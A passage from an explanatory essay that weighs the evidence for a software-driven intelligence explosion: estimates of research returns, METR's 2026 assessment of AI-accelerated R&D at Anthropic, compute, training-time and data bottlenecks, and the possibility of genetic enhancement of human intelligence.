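In this version, r depends strongly on the disputed rate of software progress. If software improved 10-fold a year, as Ho now guesses, r would be 2. It would be 0.6 at the low end of his range (2-fold) and 3.4 at the high end (50-fold). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion by drawing its uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the draws, though this share isn't meant as a probability. Explosions never occur in the fifth of draws with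 the slowest efficiency growth, but they occur in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

Eth and Davidson began with similar estimates from image recognition and other fields, mostly between 0.8 and 3.5. They raised the range to about 1 to 4 because post-training and new abilities also add to progress, each perhaps by as much as a factor of two. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had ever more compute for their experiments and a software-only loop would not. These adjustments are informed guesses, but lowering the range for fixed compute seems necessary. Ho and Whitfill calculate that such a correction could divide their own estimates by three, which would put all of them below 1.

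The evidence therefore doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. But AI software has improved quickly for the effort put into it, which makes it harder to dismiss a software explosion on the grounds that ideas get harder to find.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

The projection by Chan and colleagues described earlier, in which software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long, rests on Ho and Whitfill's results:

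1. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01.
2. The percentage growth rate of software quality is therefore proportional to A^0.39, where 0.39 is the difference between λ and β.
3. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, because 2^0.39 is about 1.31. This is why the next doubling is shorter.
4. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months.

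By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

For this to happen, AI must do all the research without waiting for people at any step. The number of effective researchers must grow in proportion to software quality. Training time and shortages of compute or data must not slow the research. λ and β must also stay the same while software becomes about 500 times better, although nobody has observed how they behave when research effort grows so quickly.

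The value of λ is a problem even at the start, because it exceeds the limit of 1 in Jones's model. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call exponents like this unrealistic. They say that the data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them, r, is still about right. But with the same r, a lower λ makes the acceleration much slower. The tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

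In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would not immediately speed up progress. Eth and Davidson suggest that the extra researchers might immediately cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the initial doubling time were one month, Chan and colleagues' nine doublings would take less than four months.

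Software may also run out of room for improvement before it gets 500 times better. Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall to zero at some limit, but they see no reason why that limit should be just above the first AI that can replace human researchers. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. Eth and Davidson also expect that training the first such AI will take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, so there should be much more efficient ways to learn. This makes a large improvement plausible, but it doesn't show that AI researchers could find it quickly.

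The year and a half begins only when AI research is fully automated. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they seem to be getting stronger.

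## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An AI company can get a lot of help from AI without making faster progress, for example if its researchers write code in half the time but wait just as long for experiments to finish. Its progress can also speed up without a self-sustaining feedback loop, because the extra speed may level off. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence that AI helps, good but partly secret evidence that progress at one company had become faster, and much less evidence that the loop could keep accelerating by itself.

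### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's figures on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and internal analyses and forecasts, and interviewed the employees responsible.

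Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report.

Their main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement about the models' abilities, so it also has to allow for the index possibly measuring them badly.

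The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. These internal models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump with no change in the trend. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could read the data that way. The internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, the safety document the company publishes with a model. Another card, published six weeks before METR's report, gave "at least" 1.5. Forecasters had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

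METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. This is a serious limitation for a theory about research, because a system can get much better at writing programs that pass tests without getting much better at deciding which programs are worth writing. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

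Readers can't settle these doubts themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but it admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. If so, companies have most reason to hide the evidence that would best show whether a feedback loop exists.

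### What else could explain the speed-up?

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but doubts that they explain why the faster pace has lasted. Most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate is redacted.

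A company also uses compute for experiments, and this may matter more than METR's figure suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Here labour includes people and AI, and R&D compute runs their experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half if R&D compute grew in proportion.

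The exponents imply that if labour and R&D compute both double, software progress doubles, with labour accounting for 55 per cent of that doubling. Applying the same split to METR's 80 per cent reduces AI labour's share of the speed-up to about 44 per cent.

Tadepalli's argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker than evidence of what it did. METR saw much more of the company's data and may already have accounted for this. Some of the gain from the extra compute would also be indirectly due to AI, since Anthropic would have had less use for that compute with slower researchers. But the split between labour and compute matters a great deal for the software route, because that route is supposed to work on a fixed stock of chips. In this model, doubling labour without adding R&D compute makes progress only 1.46 times as fast.

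### Ten times as productive?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimated how much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. AI systems improve through better software and through more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it must more than double for total progress to double. Suppose software normally supplies half of the growth: its pace must then triple. If it supplies two-thirds, its pace must rise 2.5 times. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.
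2. Software progress requires experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster than before, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of this number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary speed-up might be about 10 times.

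Cotra means by this that a researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. A team of ten would be a much smaller improvement, because its members would duplicate effort and have to keep one another informed.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that figure.

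The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. Respondents may also count work they would not have done without AI, which is probably worth less than the work they would have done anyway.

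Cotra's figure is sensitive to the compute that Tadepalli asks about. With Greenblatt's exponents, and before any allowance for harder ideas, a given speed-up in software progress would require these speed-ups in research labour:

| Software progress | If R&D compute grows no faster than before | If R&D compute speeds up in step with labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 3.5 times | 2 times |
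| 2.5 times as fast | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 times as fast | 7.4 times | 3 times |

If the right-hand column is closer to the truth, researchers who really were 12 times as productive should have made much faster progress than METR found. Either they overestimate how much AI helps them, or something else is slowing them down.

Counts of code look more objective. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day into the company's programs as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code still implies that researchers are at least twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. In the simplest one, if coding counts for half of the work, output rises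 with the square root of the amount of code, so it is 2.8 times as large. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which would be wrong if AI systems write 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

### Assistants rather than researchers

All these figures concern AI that helps people. METR's sources at Anthropic said that AI speeds up research mainly in this way and less through fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

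In September 2026 Anthropic announced that, according to its automation index, Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But people still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Claude could also lead a project without deciding which projects the company should pursue. The rise is still very steep for six months, and it would be hard to explain by generous ratings alone unless the ratings had become much more generous in that time.

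*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), a small independent trial, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to give a success rate. The trial also appeared in July, four months before METR's report, and used weaker models than those Anthropic now has internally. Still, it is some evidence that AI had got much further at carrying out experiments than at producing research that experts accept.

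This matters for the equations in the previous sections, which assume that AI does all the research. If an assistant makes each researcher ten times as productive, total output is still limited by the number of researchers. Anthropic can't remove that limit by running the assistant on more chips, because people still have to decide what it should do next.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

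Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra, to meet it the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI, as opposed to extra compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. A private version, which METR also read, was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks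 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* traces the change through two filings with the American financial regulator. On 2 November Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that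 this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. The filing therefore does not prove that a released model has doubled the pace of research.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stood on its thresholds. It doesn't appear to have done so by the end of November.

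OpenAI, which uses a different scale, rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines High as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. A model could provide that much help while the company's overall progress sped up only modestly. The next level, "Critical", is much closer to a self-sustaining loop. It requires fully automated AI research, which a company could demonstrate by making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Anthropic's twofold threshold lies between High and Critical.

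### Has progress sped up elsewhere?

In April 2026, before METR's investigation began, Epoch AI tested whether progress across the field had accelerated. It fitted straight lines and curves to four measures of AI ability, using data from 2023 onwards, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of a speed-up: Epoch's capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth.

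The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. On each individual measure, several curves that keep getting steeper also fit well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

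The result makes METR's finding less surprising, but it also suggests another explanation for part of it. A new way of building models could have steepened the trend even if people did all the research. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, so its comparison may partly reflect the same change. That would fit METR's worry that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

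In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks forecasters have confused AI's ability with its usefulness. He compares forecasts with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI at work. From June to October, the length of the tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than it would have if the trend in METR's chart had continued. It also fell behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence. Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but many tasks in real work can't be marked that way.

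Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has. His argument therefore doesn't refute METR's central estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks at a different company, but it does make generalising from that estimate to research as a whole risky. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

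### Twice as fast is not yet a runaway

A feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose people alone would make 100 units of progress a year, and each unit allows AI to contribute another half a unit. The first 100 units lead to 50 more, which lead to 25, and so on, for a total of 200. AI has doubled the pace, but if people stopped working, progress would soon stop too. If each unit led to another 0.9, the pace would be ten times what people could achieve alone. The loop would sustain itself only if each unit led to at least one more.

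With METR's figures, this simple model implies that AI would account for 38 per cent of Anthropic's current progress. Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was, and if AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the additional 0.9, it contributes 0.72 of the 1.9. Each unit of progress would then bring 0.38 of another, and the loop would have to be about 2.6 times as strong to run away. If AI's share of the acceleration is 44 per cent, each unit brings only 0.21 of another, and the loop would have to be nearly five times as strong.

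Others have reached the same conclusion by different methods. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, before METR's report, Naam argued that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the loop too weak so far. METR's finding that progress has doubled doesn't contradict either of them.

The trend in the loop's strength matters more than its present level. The simple model treats that strength as fixed, but AI that can do more of the research should contribute more for each further improvement. Cotra thinks AI's help must already be growing, because otherwise Anthropic would have slowed towards its old pace as ideas got harder to find. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the extrapolation relies on a year of evidence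 from one company to show the shape of the curve as well as its slope. Over so short a time, a trend that steepened once, in October 2025, would look much like one that steepens continuously, and only continuous steepening would lead to an explosion.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, and concluded there was a substantial risk of still faster acceleration. It isn't confident about this, because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

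The time between models is another clue, since the loop can't keep accelerating for long unless its rounds get shorter. Anthropic's three internal models finished training roughly one to two months apart, compared with the three months or more that Chan and colleagues gave for a training run. But companies can train several models at once, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much each model helped to build the next.

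The company now intends to lengthen the rounds. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he announced that Anthropic will start training its next base model in January instead of November. He also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. If a round took two months, the 14-day wait would lengthen it by nearly a quarter. Outsiders could not confirm that Anthropic had kept to the wait.

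## What could stop the software loop?

Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the loop on purpose, but other limits would apply even to a company going as fast as it could. Apart from ideas getting harder to find, which r already measures, AI researchers might run short of compute for experiments, spend months waiting for training runs, lack good training data, or depend on people for a few tasks that are hard to automate. METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within a year, but Anthropic keeps adding chips. The software route is harder because its loop must keep going on the chips that already exist.

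### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Suppose a company suddenly has ten times as many AI researchers but no extra chips for their experiments. If the researchers can think longer about each idea and test only the best ones, progress would speed up even with the same number of experiments. Thinking and compute would then be *substitutes*, meaning that more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. But if nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a large experiment, the extra researchers would only lengthen the queue for the chips. Thinking and compute would then be *complements*, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other.

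Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If thinking and compute start out equally important, extra researchers on the same chips multiply the effective amount of research like this:

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |
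| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for the loop once AI does all the research. As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find.

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1. The fixed stock of chips doesn't change the condition.
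- If σ is exactly 1, λ must first be multiplied by the weight of thinking in research. With the weight of 0.55 in Greenblatt's model, r would have to exceed about 1.8.
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

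They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the relative price of compute halves and a company responds by giving each researcher twice as much, σ is 1. A larger increase means the company is replacing people with compute. The estimate was 2.58, which implies about six times as much compute per researcher for each halving of the price. This suggests the loop could continue despite a shortage of chips.

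Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. They therefore divided each company's research compute by its training compute, which gives the number of experiments it could run at close to full scale. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

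The same history can support both answers. Suppose a company doubles its staff while its experiments and its largest training run each use 100 times as much compute. Each researcher now has 50 times as much compute for experiments, which looks like the company taking advantage of cheap chips. But if useful experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, each one now needs 100 times as much compute and costs far more, and the company can run only as many as before. In that case, it is buying more compute because its research can't do without it.

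If the stock of chips were fixed, training runs and experiments would stop growing. Their past growth still matters because it determines which reading of the history is right, and so whether AI researchers could make up for missing experiments by thinking.

The data are too weak to decide. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had almost no information about research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-scale experiments is therefore constant by assumption in the data behind the estimate of −0.10. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong".

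Their other estimate has problems too. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but it changes the result completely. When they calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves σ from above the threshold of 1 to below it, though 0.89 is close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side.

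The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. They already train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with size and extend the curve to predict how a large model will do. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But a one-off gain would only raise the limit that compute sets on progress. To remove that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that each generation could learn from smaller experiments than the last. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better extrapolations, but they call the evidence on compute mixed.

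More efficient training reduces the compute needed for each experiment, but it also lets a company train a more advanced model on the same chips. Experiments near that new frontier then take as much compute as before, so efficiency alone doesn't remove the compute limit on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves limits on experiments and training compute out of its model. If such limits matter, fewer of its random draws would lead to an explosion.

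### Waiting for the training run

If each new model takes three months to train and has to be finished before work on the next can start, a company gets at most four rounds a year. More researchers can bring more improvements to each round, but they can't make it shorter than the training run. Ord argues that growth can't be singular unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, which a fixed training time would prevent.

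Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) proposes a way to lower the floor:

1. Ignoring training time, suppose that software has to double about five times before it starts improving twice as fast. This is Forethought's rough central guess.
2. For the whole round to take half as long, training must also take half as long.
3. A company can achieve this with one more doubling of training efficiency. Instead of training a better model, it trains an equally good one with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips.
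4. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five.

With retraining, progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20 per cent more software improvement. The increase is larger if progress would otherwise have accelerated faster. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings.

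Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model, and there the delay is much longer. It begins when AI has just taken over all the research and software is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. These are the months that pass before software becomes infinite in the model:

| Doublings of software needed to double its pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 100 days | Retraining, first run takes 30 days |
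|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives while training runs still take 100 days, and retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. In the step-by-step argument, the increase is only 20 per cent because companies are assumed to shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over the research, so the runs are already short when the last tasks are automated. Retraining therefore matters more if automation comes suddenly. Forethought, which calls this work a rough research note, concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become shorter by then or improvements that need no retraining are large.

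Even the longer delays may be too short, because the AI workforce in the spreadsheet becomes more productive every day as training continues, whereas a real company usually has to finish training a model before using it. Shortening a training run from 100 days to one takes between six and seven halvings, and each halving uses up a doubling of efficiency that could have gone into a better model. A run that short also works only if the chips can still share the work efficiently.

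But a lot of progress doesn't need a new training run. Engineers can give a model better tools, make it cheaper to run, or improve it repeatedly through post-training, though Chan and colleagues say nobody has direct evidence of how much time these methods could save. The short gaps between Anthropic's recent internal models may also be a sign that three months isn't a firm minimum.

Experiments can also slow progress when each result determines what to try next. If each experiment takes a week, a series of fifty takes almost a year, whether the company has a hundred researchers or a hundred million. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual calculation, which uses past growth rates to predict what a vastly larger AI workforce would achieve, even though past research fields grew much more slowly. Chan and colleagues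 make a similar point about the equations, which economists have tested on growth of a few per cent a year. λ might be 0.8 when a field adds 5 per cent more researchers and close to zero when the number of researchers grows a millionfold.

### Learning without human examples

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and the supply isn't growing fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 there won't be enough internet data to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better at the task than they are.

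Developers have found a way round this in mathematics and programming. A model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks the answers, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so its ability needn't stop at the human level. But the check has to be quick, cheap and hard to pass with a wrong answer. If a computer takes a tenth of a second to check an answer, it can mark 100,000 attempts in under three hours. A biologist who has to grow cells for three weeks to test a prediction gets about 17 rounds of results a year. Running many tests side by side helps, but each costs money and the results are often ambiguous, so the model may learn from a fluke.

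AI research is closer to programming than to biology, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new model learns faster. But testing whether the improvement also works in the largest models requires an expensive experiment, so compute limits how much feedback the agent can get. Judging which research questions are worth months of work is even harder to practise. In a 2026 article on data limits, Forethought points out that there is plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste, and accepts that data could therefore delay the full automation of AI research.

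Once AI has taken over the research, Forethought expects limits on data to slow the loop but not stop it. A shortage of text shouldn't matter much, because software progress includes learning the same things from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Two other problems are more serious.

One thing that could stop the software loop is that training data gets harder to improve once it matches the best human work. Until now, developers have mostly removed bad data or paid for better human examples. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. To go beyond the best experts, AI would have to produce the better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a very long time, which uses scarce compute.

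The other is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about it. If AI invents a successor, there will be almost no text about it to learn from. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the methods it invents. It could write its own tutorials, but today's models need many varied examples to master a new idea, and they often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

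Forethought replies that these handicaps apply at every stage. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 4, 3 and 2.25 months. If each now takes 50 per cent longer, they take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and progress still accelerates. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the handicap staying the same size. If the work on data also grew by a third with each improvement, all three would take 6 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought expects the handicap to shrink instead, because AI should eventually discover how to learn from as few examples as people do, and the paradigm tax would then vanish. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to the level of the best experts. If progress hasn't slowed there, the effect of passing that level is probably small.

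### The tenth task

Even if compute, training and data don't limit research, a task that AI can't do could still slow it down. If a project is a fixed sequence of ten tasks that each take a person a day, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly, the project still takes one day because a person has to do the tenth. Automating 90 per cent of the work therefore makes research at most ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at those nine tasks. If AI does them only ten times as fast as people, the project takes 1.9 days, and research is about 5.3 times as fast.

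The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones behind the 1995 research model) gives a more general account in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The fixed chain has the strongest possible bottlenecks, since extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Real research is more flexible. For example, people who now approve every experiment could instead approve a plan for a hundred, which would speed up research but weaken their control over it.

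A tenfold speed-up would be enormous, but it is the maximum, and as research approaches it, improving AI at the nine tasks hardly helps. Progress can keep accelerating only if the share of work that people must do keeps shrinking. The last tasks to be automated matter most, because raising the automated share from 50 to 60 per cent raises the maximum speed-up from 2 to 2.5 times, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent raises the maximum from 50 to 100 times.

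*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this shrinkage as part of the loop. In its model, each 1 per cent rise in the level of AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If each doubling of the technology halved that share, the ceiling would double too. If it cut the share by only a tenth, the ceiling would rise by just 11 per cent, and ideas getting harder to find could easily cancel the gain.

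Davidson and colleagues model several linked research sectors and find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The ceiling on research speed then keeps rising before progress can level off at it. This applies when AI is automating hardware research as well as software research, because better chips allow more experiments and more AI researchers, so overcoming the limits no longer depends on software improvements alone.

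How much this helps depends on what counts as "fast enough." The simulation described earlier, in which growth becomes infinite within six years, assumes AI has already automated all software research, so it doesn't show that AI will ever manage the tenth task. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would delay the rest. It is also unclear whether people at Anthropic still direct Claude's research because AI can't do that job or because the company wants people to do it.

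### How much the software loop needs new chips

Even a loop that improves only software uses chips to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train new models. Cunningham and colleagues list these as three separate possible bottlenecks. If the stock of chips is fixed, using more for one leaves fewer for the others.

Past software progress may also have needed growing hardware, as the comparison of Transformers with older networks suggested. Forethought, which is otherwise sceptical of the data objection, concedes that this could "very plausibly block" a software explosion. It supposes that software might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r. Even Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models would then fall just below 1.

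Forethought's earlier assessment, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, put the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than results, and the one for chip production looks high, since building more of the same factories gives only steady exponential growth. Ranking chip technology above software still makes sense. Software improves in shorter rounds, but chip research has had much higher returns to effort, and better chips relieve the shortage of compute that could stall software.

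A shortage of compute would probably not stop software progress, because companies keep buying chips. A company could also test more ideas by using more of its chips for experiments instead of training larger models. But software would then improve only as fast as the chip supply allowed, and greatly increasing that supply requires new factories, which take years to build.

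## Could drugs and genetics raise human intelligence fast enough?

People can already do the research tasks that hold AI back, such as deciding which questions deserve a year's work. The biological route starts with working brains, which is part of what attracted Vinge to human enhancement, and only has to improve them.

### A small shift in the average

Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. The scores roughly follow a normal curve, which thins out very quickly at the ends. A small rise in the average therefore has a large effect on the number of people with exceptional scores, even if the spread stays the same:

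| Average IQ | Share above 145 | Number in a population of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 740 | 135,000 |
| 105 | 1 in 260 | 380,000 |
| 115 | 1 in 44 | 2.3 million |

A gain of five IQ points would be hard to notice in one person, but across a population it would nearly triple the number of people above 145. A gain of fifteen points would multiply that number by 17. If some of these people became geneticists and found better ways to enhance the next generation, enhancement would become self-reinforcing. Differences near the top seem to matter. *SRG 4* cites research in which test scores predicted later careers even among students in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability.

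According to the same page, average test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Fifty years at that rate adds 15 points, yet nobody observed a seventeenfold increase in the number of geniuses. Much of the rise in scores may reflect schooling and practice with abstract puzzles. The table applies to research only if higher scores come with whatever makes some researchers exceptional.

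### What drugs do for healthy adults

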